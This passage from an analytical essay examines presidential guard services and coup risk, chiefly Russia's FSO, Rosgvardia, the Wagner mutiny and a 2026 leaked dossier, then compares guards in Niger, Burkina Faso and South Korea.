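The GUO became the Federal Protective Service, or FSO, on 19 June 1996, the day of the arrests. Its powers come from a law passed that May, *Федеральный закон от 27.05.1996 № 57-ФЗ "О государственной охране"* (1996), which parliament has amended many times. The version in force in 2014 allows FSO officers to search people and vehicles at protected sites, detain suspects, close roads and run covert investigations. They may enter a home without permission to stop a crime that threatens a protected person, provided they tell a prosecutor within 24 hours. They may also call on other agencies' forces for protective operations.

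The president directs the FSO and decides how many people it employs. He may not refuse its protection while in office, so if he distrusts his guards, he can replace them but cannot lawfully go without protection. Only an FSO officer's direct superiors may interfere in the officer's work, so a minister or the head of the FSB has no right to order the president's bodyguards to leave.

When Korzhakov's SBP answered directly to Yeltsin, no general stood between the president and his chief bodyguard, but the chief bodyguard became powerful in his own right. According to Galeotti, the SBP came under the FSO's supervision after 1996. This reduced the danger of an overly powerful bodyguard but partly restored the danger of a disloyal director, who might again be able to give the chief bodyguard a written order, as Plekhanov did. The president's main protection against this is his personal relationship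 with the director and the chief bodyguard.

The FSO also supplies bodyguards to the prime minister, the prosecutor general, the chairmen of both houses of parliament and the heads of the constitutional and supreme courts. An impeachment would require the agreement of both houses and both courts, so anyone organising one would have to do it in the presence of guards from the president's own service.

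Most outside estimates put the FSO's size between 20,000 and 50,000 people, compared with just over 5,000 in the Ninth Directorate in the mid-1980s. Much of the growth came from the communications staff the FSO took over after 2003, so only a small part of its staff work as guards. The Presidential Regiment, formerly the Kremlin regiment, supplies sentries and ceremonial troops for the Kremlin, and many of its soldiers are conscripts. The SBP provides the bodyguards who travel with the president.

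### A guard service that runs opinion polls

The FSO also tells the president what Russians think of him. A 2004 decree makes it responsible for monitoring social and political trends, work it inherited along with the communications staff. *What Putin reads* (Pertsev and Solopov, 2020) cites a 2012 article in which FSO officials put its output at about 500 studies a year, covering more than 400,000 people. The monitoring system, Kontur, goes back to a Soviet project for managing the country after a nuclear war.

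These polls affect policy. A source told Pertsev and Solopov that in 2020 the FSO found widespread anger at the pandemic restrictions. Vladimir Putin then pressed Moscow's mayor to lift them early, before a vote on constitutional changes.

Kremlin officials trust the FSO because it does not try to flatter them, but several consider its poll results too gloomy. One former official used to average its figures with the state pollster's, which were too optimistic. Sociologists have more basic doubts, because FSO officers sometimes question people in shopping centres or at factory gates, and few Russians will speak naturally to someone who obviously works for a security service.

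The pessimism may be sincere, but a protection service also stands to gain from it, since a worried president is likely to want more protection.

The FSO also watches other security agencies. In *Inside Russia's Intelligence Services*, written for the European Council on Foreign Relations in 2016, Galeotti describes the FSO's director, Evgeny Murov, as an informal check on their reports. Murov could tell Putin when another service's case rested on weak evidence or self-interest. By then he had been director for sixteen years and showed no sign of wanting a higher post. Dmitry Kochnev succeeded him in May 2016.

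### From bodyguard to minister

Putin changed the guard chiefs much faster than China's leaders did. Yuri Krapivin, the FSO director under Yeltsin, left on 7 May 2000, the day of Putin's inauguration, and Murov took over eleven days later. Viktor Zolotov became head of the SBP the same year. Zolotov had stood beside Korzhakov and Yeltsin on the tank in August 1991, according to The Moscow Times' *A Bigger Bludgeon*. He then went to St Petersburg to guard its mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, and later Putin.

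Zolotov ran Putin's personal protection until 2013, then took command of the Interior Ministry's troops. On 5 April 2016 Putin put those troops into a new National Guard, Rosgvardia, and made Zolotov its head. He reported directly to Putin and joined the Security Council.

Rosgvardia took over the Interior Ministry's interior troops, OMON riot police, SOBR rapid-response police and a company that rents out security guards. SWP (2016), a German research institute, put the total at 350,000 to 400,000. But Galeotti points out in *National Guard the watchdog that could break the leash* that about 200,000 of them worked for the security company, guarding banks or watching for shoplifters. That leaves about 180,000 troops and police. Of these forces, the Dzerzhinsky Division, based on the edge of Moscow, would matter most in a palace coup.

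Putin may have wanted a force that would suppress protests without hesitation. The interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, was a career policeman, and some local police commanders had complained about having to break up harmless demonstrations. SWP also saw Rosgvardia as a means of disciplining disloyal members of the elite. Galeotti considers this second purpose more important, since large protests did not seem imminent in 2016. Any coup would now have to include Rosgvardia or disable it.

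Alexei Dyumin, a deputy head of the SBP, rose even faster. In less than a year he went from Putin's security detail to deputy defence minister and then governor of the Tula region. One of Galeotti's anonymous sources says the Kremlin also tried to make him head of military intelligence. The service resisted, and the FSB, which did not want outsiders imposed on the agencies, supported it.

### Praetorians or servants?

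The case for calling the FSO praetorian rests on its access to the president and the posts its former officers have held. It guards the president, carries his calls, sends him reports and watches his other services. One former officer commands a large force of riot police and another became a governor. Korzhakov had already shown how much influence a chief bodyguard could acquire. Galeotti also repeats a defector's story that Murov and Zolotov once drew up a list of people to kill so that Putin could take power, but gave up because the list was too long. He does not vouch for the story, and even if it is true, they were plotting on Putin's behalf.

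Galeotti finds no evidence that the FSO campaigned for power. He thinks Putin promotes bodyguards because he knows and trusts them. Promotion also separates them from their old colleagues, and a former bodyguard who runs a province or a rival force develops his own interests. If Galeotti's source on the Dyumin affair is right, other agencies could sometimes keep the president's bodyguards out.

Galeotti's explanation fits the evidence better. The FSO has considerable political weight, but all of it depends on the president, and Korzhakov lost his influence in a day. The record cannot show how the service would behave if a president were losing power. No coalition of generals and ministers is known to have asked its chiefs to change sides between 1991 and 2022, and the chiefs' obedience in ordinary times is weak evidence of how they would respond.

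### Gleb Karakulov's account

Gleb Karakulov, an FSO captain and communications engineer, has described the service from the inside. He joined in 2009 and made more than 180 trips with the president or prime minister. On 14 October 2022, during an official visit to Kazakhstan, he slipped away from his colleagues and flew to Istanbul with his wife and daughter.

Karakulov's unit travelled ahead of Putin with a lorryload of equipment, including an insulated booth, about eight feet high, for Putin's secure calls. Karakulov never saw Putin with a mobile phone and believed that all of Putin's information came from people close to him. Staff spent two weeks in quarantine before they could join Putin on his armoured train. In Sochi, officers sent off an empty plane and a motorcade to make it look as if Putin had left, and his offices in different cities looked identical. These deceptions mean fewer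 people can betray his whereabouts, but they make him more dependent on the few who know.

Officers called Putin "Boss" and mostly adored him, according to Meduza's *‘I consider the president a war criminal’* (2023). Karakulov's colleagues seemed to relish the war in Ukraine, even though some FSO staff had died there. He assumed that others privately shared his doubts but had no way of finding them. Because he kept quiet, his colleagues presumably took him for an enthusiast, and he may have misjudged some of them in the same way. Such silence would also make it hard for unhappy officers to organise anything. Karakulov fled instead, as did Mikhail Zhilin, an engineer at an FSO centre in Siberia. Kazakhstan sent Zhilin back to Russia, where he received a prison sentence of six and a half years.

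Karakulov never spoke to Putin and was not a bodyguard, so his account is good evidence of routines but poor evidence of what the FSO's leaders thought. The interviews came from the Dossier Center, which the exiled Putin opponent Mikhail Khodorkovsky funds. The Associated Press confirmed Karakulov's identity through three sources but could not verify the details of his escape, according to its report *‘He’s a war criminal’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

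### Who would have to agree to an arrest?

Putin kept Yeltsin's division of the KGB and added Rosgvardia to it. By 2022 four organisations could have made or stopped an arrest.

| Organisation | What it could contribute | What holds it in check |
|---|---|---|
| FSO | Access to the president, his movements and his calls | The president's direct control; too few troops to hold Moscow |
| FSB | Warning of plots, investigators, special forces | FSO reports on other agencies; Rosgvardia's troops |
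| Rosgvardia | The Dzerzhinsky Division and riot police | FSB surveillance; the army's heavier weapons |
| Army | Armoured divisions near the capital | FSB surveillance; Rosgvardia's troops |

The FSB's power over the army comes from its military counterintelligence branch, which covers the armed forces and other militarised bodies, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *FSB military counterintelligence*. A general planning to move tanks against the president would have to hide this from the FSB officers assigned to his forces, or recruit them.

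The easiest way to arrest the president would begin with the FSO. Its director and the head of the SBP could probably detain him with a handful of men, and perhaps one could do it alone by deceiving or removing the other. The FSB would have to join them or fail to notice. Rosgvardia and the army would not need to take part, but if one tried to free the president, the other would have to side with the plotters.

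If the FSO refused to allow the president's arrest, the plotters would have to fight their way in. They would need FSB special forces, Rosgvardia or army units, so more people would have to know in advance. The president might also escape or make a call during the fighting. The FSO's consent is not strictly necessary, but an arrest without it would look much more like a military coup than a palace coup.

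A plotter in 2022 would have had to win over at least two chiefs who competed for Putin's attention and, unlike Kryuchkov in 1991, could not have ordered either to obey. This makes the president safer, but Lassila and Zavadskaya (2023), in *Russia after the Wagner mutiny*, argue that this kind of counterbalancing may eventually undermine the state's control of violence. They also think the system teaches officials to avoid taking the initiative, which would make it hard to assemble a plot but might also delay the rescue of a captured president.

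If the president were arrested, the prime minister would become acting president. He already has FSO bodyguards, and Russian law also provides protection for former presidents, so the FSO could guard both the acting president and the arrested one.

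## Moscow's defence in the Wagner mutiny and Putin's guards since 2023

The Wagner Group, which drove towards Moscow in June 2023, was outside the system in which the FSO, the FSB, Rosgvardia and the army kept one another in check. It was a mercenary company run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a former convict who had grown rich by catering for the Kremlin. Putin said after the mutiny that the state had fully funded Wagner, at a cost of almost 200 billion roubles in a year, according to the investigative site The Insider.

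On 10 June the defence ministry gave all volunteer formations until 1 July to sign contracts with it, and Putin publicly supported the order three days later. Prigozhin refused. He had spent months insulting the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov. On the evening of 23 June he accused Shoigu of attacking his men and announced a "march for justice". The ministry denied the attack.

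Prigozhin wanted Shoigu and Gerasimov removed but did not demand that Putin go, so this was a mutiny and not a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition. The journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, writing for the research centre CEPA (2023), also call it a mutiny and say Prigozhin was trying to renegotiate his contract.

### What stood between Wagner and Moscow

Prigozhin announced at about two in the morning on 24 June that his men had crossed into Russia from Ukraine, according to *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023). By a quarter past five they had surrounded the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, the main command post for the war. Other columns drove north on the M-4 motorway.

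Most of the army was in Ukraine. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian security officers had no desire to fight Wagner mercenaries* (2023), Sergey Migdal, a former Israeli police and intelligence officer, lists the forces left in Moscow: Rosgvardia's elite units, the FSB's special forces centre and the FSO's own troops, thousands of people in all. Planes full of paratroopers were on their way from other regions. The military blogger Rybar said more reserves were coming from St Petersburg by train, according to News Gazette's *Could Yevgeny Prigozhin really have captured Moscow?* These reports suggest that the forces defending the capital were still assembling while Wagner was on the road.

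The deployments that people filmed or photographed were less impressive. Diggers tore up the motorway, and traffic police tried to block it with lorries and construction equipment. Some Rosgvardia checkpoints had anti-tank weapons, but others had nothing heavier than an automatic grenade launcher, which is useless against tanks. The Insider found only one recorded movement of heavy equipment in central Russia that day, a battery of six howitzers that reportedly came from the Nizhny Novgorod region.

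Rosgvardia's Chechen units, in practice the personal guard of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, set off for Rostov but did not arrive while Wagner held the city. Others filmed themselves on a bridge in Kolomna, promising to bury the traitors. Kolomna is south-east of Moscow and not on the M-4, the highway Wagner was taking towards the capital.

Very little is known about what the FSO did. Its ordinary job was to guard Putin and the Kremlin, and no fighting came near either. A presidential aircraft flew north-west from Moscow that afternoon, which started rumours that Putin's guards had moved him out of the city, but his spokesman said he was working in the Kremlin.

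### How far the column got

Prigozhin said his leading units came within 200 kilometres of Moscow. The Insider could confirm their presence only as far north as the village of Krasnoye in the Lipetsk region, 380 kilometres from the Moscow ring road. The introduction to Pir-Budagyan's timeline puts some of them in Kolomna, about 120 kilometres away, but the timeline traces this to rumours that Rybar had passed on. People may have mistaken the Chechens on the bridge for Wagner.

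Prigozhin's figure is possible, since reports placed Wagner in Yelets, near Krasnoye, by 2:30 p.m., almost five hours before he announced the retreat. But he was boasting, so 380 kilometres is the safer estimate.

Prigozhin also claimed to have 25,000 men. The Israeli military expert David Sharp told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the videos showed nothing on that scale, since even a few thousand fighters and their ammunition would need hundreds of lorries. The Insider cites an estimate of about 1,000 vehicles for the march on Moscow, enough for several thousand men.

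Only the air force made a serious attempt to stop the column. Wagner's gunners, who had a Pantsir anti-aircraft system, shot down six helicopters and an Il-22 command plane. The Insider reports the deaths of at least eight people on the plane and three helicopter crew, Borogan and Soldatov say at least 12 pilots died, and Novaya Gazeta Europe reports 13 to 20 dead. The aircraft destroyed one armoured vehicle, two pickups and a lorry, according to Oryx, a project that tallies losses from photographs. At least four crews reportedly held their fire, saying there were civilian cars on the road.

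### Why Prigozhin turned back

At 7.25 p.m. Prigozhin announced that his columns were returning to camp to avoid spilling Russian blood. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, took much of the credit. He said that Putin telephoned him and that he then persuaded Prigozhin to drop his demands and move to Belarus. He also suggested that Prigozhin had given way because a Belarusian brigade was ready to defend Moscow. Five empty Russian transport planes flew to Belarus that evening and left empty the next day, which gives the brigade story some support, though Lukashenko had reason to exaggerate his role.

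Prigozhin also held talks in the captured headquarters with General Vladimir Alekseyev, whose military intelligence service had helped to build Wagner. Jack Watling infers in RUSI's *Wagner's March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake* (2023) that negotiations continued throughout the march. Alexei Dyumin, the former presidential bodyguard who governed Tula, reportedly negotiated with Prigozhin too, but his press office denied it.

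Prigozhin probably stopped mainly because nobody important had joined him. Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, thinks Prigozhin expected many officers to stay neutral and parts of the elite to join him once he was winning, perhaps including former members of Putin's security detail. The officers mostly stayed neutral. But at 10 a.m. Putin went on television and called the mutiny treason, after which no minister or general could support Wagner without openly defying the president.

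Migdal points out that Wagner also depended on the defence ministry for ammunition. If Prigozhin had gone on, he would have had to fight street by street in a city of about 13 million people, with no allies and no fresh supplies.

### Did the security forces hold, or wait?

On 27 June, Viktor Zolotov, the head of Rosgvardia, told reporters that he and his colleagues had deliberately concentrated their forces on the approaches to Moscow, because Wagner would have gone through a scattered force "like a knife through butter" (TASS's *National Guard chief explains why Wagner was able to advance so rapidly*). He also told TASS that Wagner might have reached Moscow but could not have taken it (TASS's *PMC Wagner had no chance to take Moscow*).

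Concentrating a weak force around the capital makes military sense and fits what Migdal and Rybar reported. But in The Moscow Times' *Russian National Guard Eyes Tanks After Wagner Mutiny* (2023), Zolotov admits that Rosgvardia had no tanks or long-range heavy weapons. His "striking force" would therefore have relied on other services to stop armour at a distance. Zolotov had an embarrassing day to explain and was asking for tanks, so he had reason to describe his men as both excellent and under-equipped.

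William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Russia's security services and decision-makers had appeared "adrift" for much of the mutiny. Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that Putin had issued no orders for most of the day. Both governments were hostile to Putin, but their account fits the use of diggers on the motorway better than Zolotov's does.

Further south, the security forces did not resist. Rosgvardia troops in Rostov ignored Wagner's passing columns, and those at the Bugaevka border crossing surrendered along with the border guards. FSB officers in Rostov barricaded themselves in their building, while the agency's headquarters called on Wagner's own fighters to arrest Prigozhin. Komin compares the officers' behaviour to a "go slow" strike.

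Fear partly explains this. Migdal asks why an ordinary policeman or conscript should try to stop a professional mercenary when he could say his car had broken down or he had misunderstood the order. Borogan and Soldatov add that a general in Rostov could not be sure Prigozhin had lost Putin's favour. If the general opened fire and the two men then made a deal, Putin might blame him for the bloodshed. They did make a deal that evening, and the authorities dropped the charges.

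Most units outside the capital therefore seem to have waited, and the forces inside it never had to choose a side. Zolotov may be right that they would have fought. No unit in Moscow is known to have gone over to Wagner, which supports his claim, but Wagner was still hours away, and units that meant to wait and see would have behaved the same way.

Putin benefited when others waited to take sides. In a palace coup, such waiting usually helps the plotters, who already hold the ruler and only need everyone else not to intervene. Prigozhin, however, had not captured anyone important in Moscow. Putin was free and on television, so each hour in which nobody joined Wagner made its defeat look more likely, as Singh's theory would predict. Watling argues that no elite faction could tell which side the people in its own organisations would take, so none could be confident of surviving if it moved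 first.

Borogan and Soldatov think the security agencies learned that it is safer to stay out of quarrels within Putin's circle. If so, they might also stay out of one that began with the FSO locking Putin in his residence.

### Tanks for Rosgvardia

Prigozhin died on 23 August 2023, when an explosion brought down his private jet. His mutiny had already strengthened Rosgvardia. On 27 June, Zolotov announced that his troops would receive tanks and other heavy weapons, though he said the deliveries would depend on funding (Meduza, *Russian National Guard head says his forces to receive heavy weaponry*, 2023). A few hours earlier, the defence ministry had announced that it was preparing to take over Wagner's equipment.

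Later that year the Kremlin allowed regional governors to set up armed units for use in wartime. Lassila and Zavadskaya note that Rosgvardia supervises the creation of these units, and they see this as a way to expand its powers against possible threats from the army and the Interior Ministry. The Interior Ministry had also been trying to rebuild some armed strength. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The grey guard* (2023), the minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, doubled the size of a special police squad called Grom, and the parliamentary deputy Alexander Khinshtein, who had once handled Zolotov's public relations, criticised him for it.

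In February 2026 Putin gave Rosgvardia a general staff, responsible for keeping its troops ready for combat, planning their use and gathering intelligence. The Moscow Times' *Putin Expands Rosgvardia's Role* (2026) reports that an influx of people and hardware is speeding up the force's transformation, though it is unclear how many tanks it has received.

A Rosgvardia with armour and its own planners would have a better chance of stopping another mutiny like Wagner's. It would also be harder for the army to overpower, and the army's heavier weapons were one of the main checks on Rosgvardia. Putin has accepted this risk, a clear example of the guardianship dilemma, presumably because he trusts Zolotov, his former chief bodyguard. He would have to decide again whether to accept it if someone else replaced Zolotov.

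### The dossier of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 IStories, a Russian investigative outlet in Riga, published a leaked report by an unnamed European Union country's intelligence service (*Vladimir Putin Fears an Assassination Attempt and a Coup* (2026)). CNN and the *Financial Times* also obtained it. According to the report, the Kremlin had worried since early March about leaks and a possible plot, and Putin particularly feared that members of his own elite would try to kill him with a drone.

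The dossier mostly describes the FSO's precautions. Visitors to the presidential administration go through two levels of screening, including a full body search. People who work near Putin may not use mobile phones or any device with internet access, and may travel only in FSO vehicles. The homes of his cooks, photographers and bodyguards have surveillance systems. Putin and his family no longer visit their usual residences near Moscow and at Valdai. He sometimes works for weeks in bunkers, many of them in the southern Krasnodar region, while the media show recorded footage.

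Some of this is plausible because the FSO defector Gleb Karakulov had already described similar precautions. Putting cameras in the bodyguards' homes would be a new step, because it means treating the guards themselves as possible plotters. The dossier does not identify who watches the recordings. If the FSO does, the cameras may help it catch a disloyal bodyguard but will do little to stop a plot by the FSO's own director.

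The dossier also describes a quarrel over who should protect the army's leaders. A bomb killed Lieutenant General Fanil Sarvarov in Moscow on 22 December 2025. At a meeting with Putin three days later, Gerasimov blamed the intelligence services for failing to anticipate such attacks. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, replied that nobody could prevent them all and criticised the defence ministry for having no protection unit of its own. Zolotov said he had no men to spare, then annoyed Gerasimov by offering him security advice.

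Putin afterwards met the FSO's director, Dmitry Kochnev, and the service extended its protection to ten senior officers. Gerasimov had previously been the only general it protected. The dossier treats this as a victory for Gerasimov, but it may also have suited Putin, because generals whom coup plotters might need to recruit would now have the president's bodyguards beside them all day, much as members of China's Politburo do.

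Mikhail Mizintsev is a surprising name on the list because he apparently left the army in 2023, became a deputy commander of Wagner, and was Prigozhin's preferred candidate to replace Shoigu. He may have returned to favour since then, but the dossier gives no explanation for his inclusion.

### The FSO and Moscow's internet

The dossier lists periodic shutdowns of communications networks in some districts of Moscow among the measures to protect Putin. Russian authorities usually justify such shutdowns as a defence against drones, which can use mobile networks for guidance. Other media had reported that the FSB was behind the large shutdowns in Moscow. About a month before the dossier appeared, a former FSB officer told IStories that the FSO was responsible, but the outlet held the story back because it had no second source. It now regards the dossier as the second source.

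The attribution is therefore fairly good but not certain, since the European service might have heard the claim from the same person or from someone he had spoken to. It also applies only to these shutdowns. *Rising tensions within Russia's ruling elite* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, attributes Russia's wider internet censorship, including the near-total blocking of the messaging app Telegram, mainly to the FSB, law enforcement and the communications regulator. That campaign has disrupted business and even communication among soldiers at the front.

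If the FSO can have Moscow's mobile networks switched off, it has an advantage that Turkey's plotters lacked in 2016, when Erdoğan reached the public through a journalist's phone. The FSO already carried Putin's official calls. A director who turned against him could now also try to keep the rest of the city from hearing about it, although he would still need control of the television stations. The same power would also hinder plotters outside the FSO, who might lose mobile service when they needed to coordinate.

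### What IStories confirmed and what others doubted

Besides the former officer's account of the shutdowns, IStories had several sources who confirmed that Putin had become more afraid of a plot. A serving FSB officer complained that his unit could hardly get permission for wiretaps in non-political criminal cases because the equipment was being used to monitor the government and other state bodies. The outlet also noted that no member of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had been invited to that year's Victory Day parade. It did not list the cameras in staff homes, the ten generals or the claim about Shoigu among the points it had confirmed.

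Shoigu had lost the defence ministry in May 2024 and become secretary of the Security Council. The dossier links him to the risk of a coup because he supposedly still had influence in the high command and because investigators had arrested his former first deputy, Ruslan Tsalikov, on 5 March 2026. According to the dossier, the arrest broke an informal promise of safety to the elite and made Shoigu's own prosecution more likely. It describes a motive but no plan, and it names no one who had agreed to help him.

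Meduza's *Signal or scoop?* (2026) presents both sides of the argument. Roman Anin, the founder of IStories, defends the dossier. He says Shoigu led a rich and powerful clan, and that when one member loses his protection, the others know they have lost theirs too and have reason to strike first. Andrey Pertsev, who had earlier reported on the FSO's opinion polls, replies that the clan has been "steamrolled". He questions whether Shoigu has any allies left in the army, saying that Shoigu's people ran the ministry's contracts and supplies, not its troops, and that he could not even fill the Security Council's staff with loyalists.

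Pertsev also doubts the claim about bunkers. In the weeks before the leak, Putin held several public events a week, some attended by hundreds of people. These appearances are good evidence that he wasn't living underground that spring, but the dossier says only that he has "often" used bunkers since the war began.

Finally, he argues that Western intelligence would be the last to know about a real plot, and would probably keep quiet if it did find out. The Wagner mutiny supports only the second claim. American intelligence officials briefed senior members of their government about Prigozhin's plans on 21 June 2023, two days before he moved, but they kept quiet, partly because they feared that Putin would accuse them of organising a coup. A palace coup might still be harder to detect, because it might need only a few conversations, whereas Prigozhin had to assemble a column of vehicles.

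Other observers mostly accept that Putin is frightened and reject the story about Shoigu. In DW's *How real is a coup threat against Russia's president?* (2026), the political analyst Ekaterina Schulmann says Putin's concern for his safety is genuine. Abbas Gallyamov, Putin's former speechwriter, agrees but considers Shoigu too weak to matter. Mark Galeotti suspects the leak was a "psyop" to make the Russian elite paranoid. Alexandra Prokopenko, a former adviser at Russia's central bank, says a plot would be difficult for anyone because each powerful patron has his own followers and his own access to Putin, and the patrons have little practice in acting together.

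OSW considers the reports of tighter security credible. It considers a Shoigu coup highly improbable, because Russian counterintelligence would probably have discovered the plot before a foreign service did. It suggests the leak may have been meant to weaken Putin, to warn him that his policies were destabilising Russia, or to help Shoigu's rivals get rid of Shoigu.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about Shoigu. To arrest Putin, he would need the FSO or enough troops to overpower it, and nobody has shown that he had either. But Putin could have cameras put in his cook's kitchen because he feared a plot, even if there was none, so the dossier's account of the precautions may be accurate even if it is wrong about the danger.

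### What the number 812 counts

On 31 August 2026 the Russian government's legal portal published a decree by Putin that raised the maximum staff of the FSO's central apparatus from 785 to 812. The new limit applies retroactively from 1 July 2026, according to the parliamentary newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*.

The news site Verstka had already reported the change at the end of June. prm.ua correctly described Verstka's source as a draft, but by 2 July Lrytas' *Apėmė nerimas?* (2026), a Lithuanian report, stated that Putin had signed it. The early-summer and 31 August reports therefore concern the same 27 posts.

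The limit was 600 in 2004 and reached 725 in 2010, where it stayed for almost 13 years. Putin raised it to 760 in late 2022, to 775 from January 2024 and to 785 from January 2025, according to Meduza's *For the fourth time since ordering the full-scale invasion of Ukraine* (2026). The wartime increases total 87 posts, or 12 percent. The latest rise is weak evidence of a sudden scare, because the decree gives no reason for it and the wartime increases began more than three years before the alleged plot of 2026.

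The figure covers military and civilian staff at the FSO's headquarters. Like some other reports, RBC-Ukraine's *Putin is now protected by more than 800 security service personnel* (2026) wrongly describes them as his bodyguards. If the whole FSO has 20,000 to 50,000 people, as most outsiders estimate, the headquarters accounts for 2 to 4 percent of its staff. Putin's bodyguards belong to the Presidential Security Service, a separate part of the FSO, and the decree does not show whether that service has grown or shrunk.

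## Niger in 2023 and Seoul in 2025: guards who seized a president and guards who shielded one

Niger's presidential guard turned against President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, when its commander locked him up. In January 2025, South Korea's presidential bodyguards stopped investigators from arresting President Yoon Suk Yeol, but most of them stood aside when investigators returned twelve days later. Putin's guards have not yet had to choose between him and people trying to remove him.

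Yoon's arrest was not a coup, because a court had issued the warrant and nobody took power by carrying it out. But television footage, police statements and a series of trials document it in far more detail than any palace coup, so it offers unusually good evidence of how individual guards decide what to do.

### Niamey, 26 July 2023

General Abdourahamane Tchiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard since 2011. Bazoum inherited him from the previous president, Mahamadou Issoufou, much as Hu Jintao inherited his guard chief from Jiang Zemin. Bazoum had good reason to keep him, because the guard had repelled an attack on the palace two days before Bazoum's inauguration in April 2021.

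By the summer of 2023 Bazoum was reportedly about to replace Tchiani. Tchiani said he acted because the country's security was getting worse. The planned dismissal explains the timing better, but reports of it come largely from people on Bazoum's side.

On the morning of 26 July guardsmen closed off the presidential complex in Niamey, the capital, with Bazoum, his wife and their son inside. The guards already controlled the gates, so they did not have to storm the complex. The presidency announced on social media that some of the guards had started an "anti-republican" movement and had failed to win over the other forces, and that the army and the National Guard were ready to attack those guards if they did not see sense. Supporters of Bazoum marched towards the palace, and the guards drove them off with warning shots.

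Late that evening an air force officer, Colonel-Major Amadou Abdramane, announced on state television that Bazoum's government was over. Nine other officers appeared with him, in the uniforms of several services. Viewers could not tell how many troops these men could bring, but the uniforms suggested that the guard was no longer acting alone. The next day the army's chief of staff endorsed the takeover, and on 28 July Tchiani presented himself as the head of the new junta.

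### Why the army joined

The army command said it wanted to avoid a bloody clash between the services and to protect Bazoum and his family. This is plausible, though it may not be the full explanation. Soldiers attacking the complex would have had to fight the guard in the middle of the capital with the president in the crossfire, while Tchiani only had to hold his position. Holding Bazoum also helped him deter foreign intervention, which the West African bloc ECOWAS was threatening. In August 2023 two Western officials told the Associated Press that the junta had said it would kill Bazoum if neighbouring countries intervened.

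Some officers had other reasons to join. Bazoum had removed General Salifou Mody as chief of staff a few months earlier, and Mody became the junta's defence minister. Moussa Salaou Barmou, the head of the special forces, became chief of staff. It is not known whether they had agreed to the coup beforehand or joined once they saw that nobody was attacking the guard.

The army's threat to attack may never have been serious. Bazoum's staff published it, and they had good reason to make the army sound loyal and ready. Singh would explain the change by how commanders watch one another. If some were waiting to see what the others did, each hour without an attack would have made the coup look safer to join.

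Unlike Gorbachev at Foros, Bazoum kept his telephone at first. He refused to resign, spoke to foreign leaders, posted a defiant message on the first morning and published an article in *The Washington Post* a week later. None of this brought the army back to his side, so a captive ruler's ability to speak helps him much less once the commanders have publicly backed the coup.

### Burkina Faso, where the army marched

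Eight years earlier, the presidential guard in neighbouring Burkina Faso had attempted a similar coup and failed. The Regiment of Presidential Security had about 1,300 men and some of the country's best weapons. On 16 September 2015, two days after an official commission recommended disbanding the regiment, its soldiers burst into a cabinet meeting and seized the interim president, Michel Kafando, and the prime minister, Isaac Zida. General Gilbert Diendéré, who had long run security for the previous president, declared himself leader the next day.

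Crowds protested against the coup, and the guards killed about a dozen people. On 21 September army units from provincial garrisons drove to the capital and told the regiment to disarm. Diendéré backed down, and Kafando was back in office on the 23rd. When some of the guards still refused to give up their weapons, the army attacked their camp. A court later sentenced Diendéré to twenty years in prison.

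The two guards had similar leverage at the start, but Diendéré released Kafando from the palace within a couple of days, so the army had less reason to fear for the president's life. The army also had more to gain by fighting, because ordinary soldiers resented the regiment's privileges and the public clearly opposed it. In Niamey, the guard's opponents had perhaps a day to organise before the generals switched to the guard's side.

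### Bazoum and the guard since 2023

Tchiani has never released Bazoum. In June 2024 a court stripped Bazoum of his immunity, which cleared the way for a treason trial, but no trial has followed. His lawyers again called for his immediate release at the third anniversary of the coup, according to CRIDEM's *Niger : les avocats du président déchu Bazoum réclament sa libération immédiate*. On 25 September 2026 the junta rejected appeals to free him that France and Canada had made at a United Nations human rights review in Geneva. An editorial in the Nigerien newspaper *L'Enquêteur*, reprinted by PlaneteAfrique as *Le piège Bazoum* (2026), calls him a "poisoned" trophy whom Tchiani can neither try nor release.

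The guard benefited from the coup. In allAfrica's *Mali: The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026), Moussa Traoure describes Niger as having two armies: the guard, which gets the best equipment and the safest postings, and the rest, which fights the jihadists. McMahon and Slantchev would expect a grave threat to keep guardians loyal, but most of the soldiers being killed were not from the guard in Niamey.

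On the night of 28 August 2026, young soldiers from the front mutinied against Tchiani. They tried to seize the presidential palace and state television, then dug in at the airport's military base, according to allAfrica's *Niger: Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés* (2026). State media reported "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The mutineers outnumbered the guards sent against them and held the base for hours. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) credits Russia's Africa Corps, which has only 200 to 300 men in the country, with turning the fight against them through ground and air support.

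The guard stayed loyal in 2026, as expected of a unit whose privileges depended on its former commander. But it could not retake an airbase by itself, so the army could probably have beaten it in 2023, though with losses. On 11 September Tchiani replaced Barmou as chief of staff. Traoure doubts that this will help, because changing generals does not relieve the soldiers' shortage of ammunition.

### Whom did Yoon's guards have to obey?

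Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and parliament voted it down within hours. On 14 December it impeached him, which suspended his powers but left him president until the Constitutional Court ruled. The Corruption Investigation Office, an agency that handles crimes by senior officials, wanted to question him about insurrection. He ignored its summonses, and on 31 December a Seoul court issued warrants to detain him and to search his residence.

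The Presidential Security Service, some of whose officers had helped Chun Doo-hwan isolate a president in 1979, still had a legal duty to protect Yoon. The law governing the service allows officers to control entry to a protected zone, search people and take other steps needed to prevent harm, but it does not expressly allow them to keep out investigators with a warrant. The service's chief, Park Chong-jun, relied on a rule in the Criminal Procedure Act that requires the consent of the person in charge before anyone searches a place containing military secrets. The judge had written on the search warrant that this rule did not apply.

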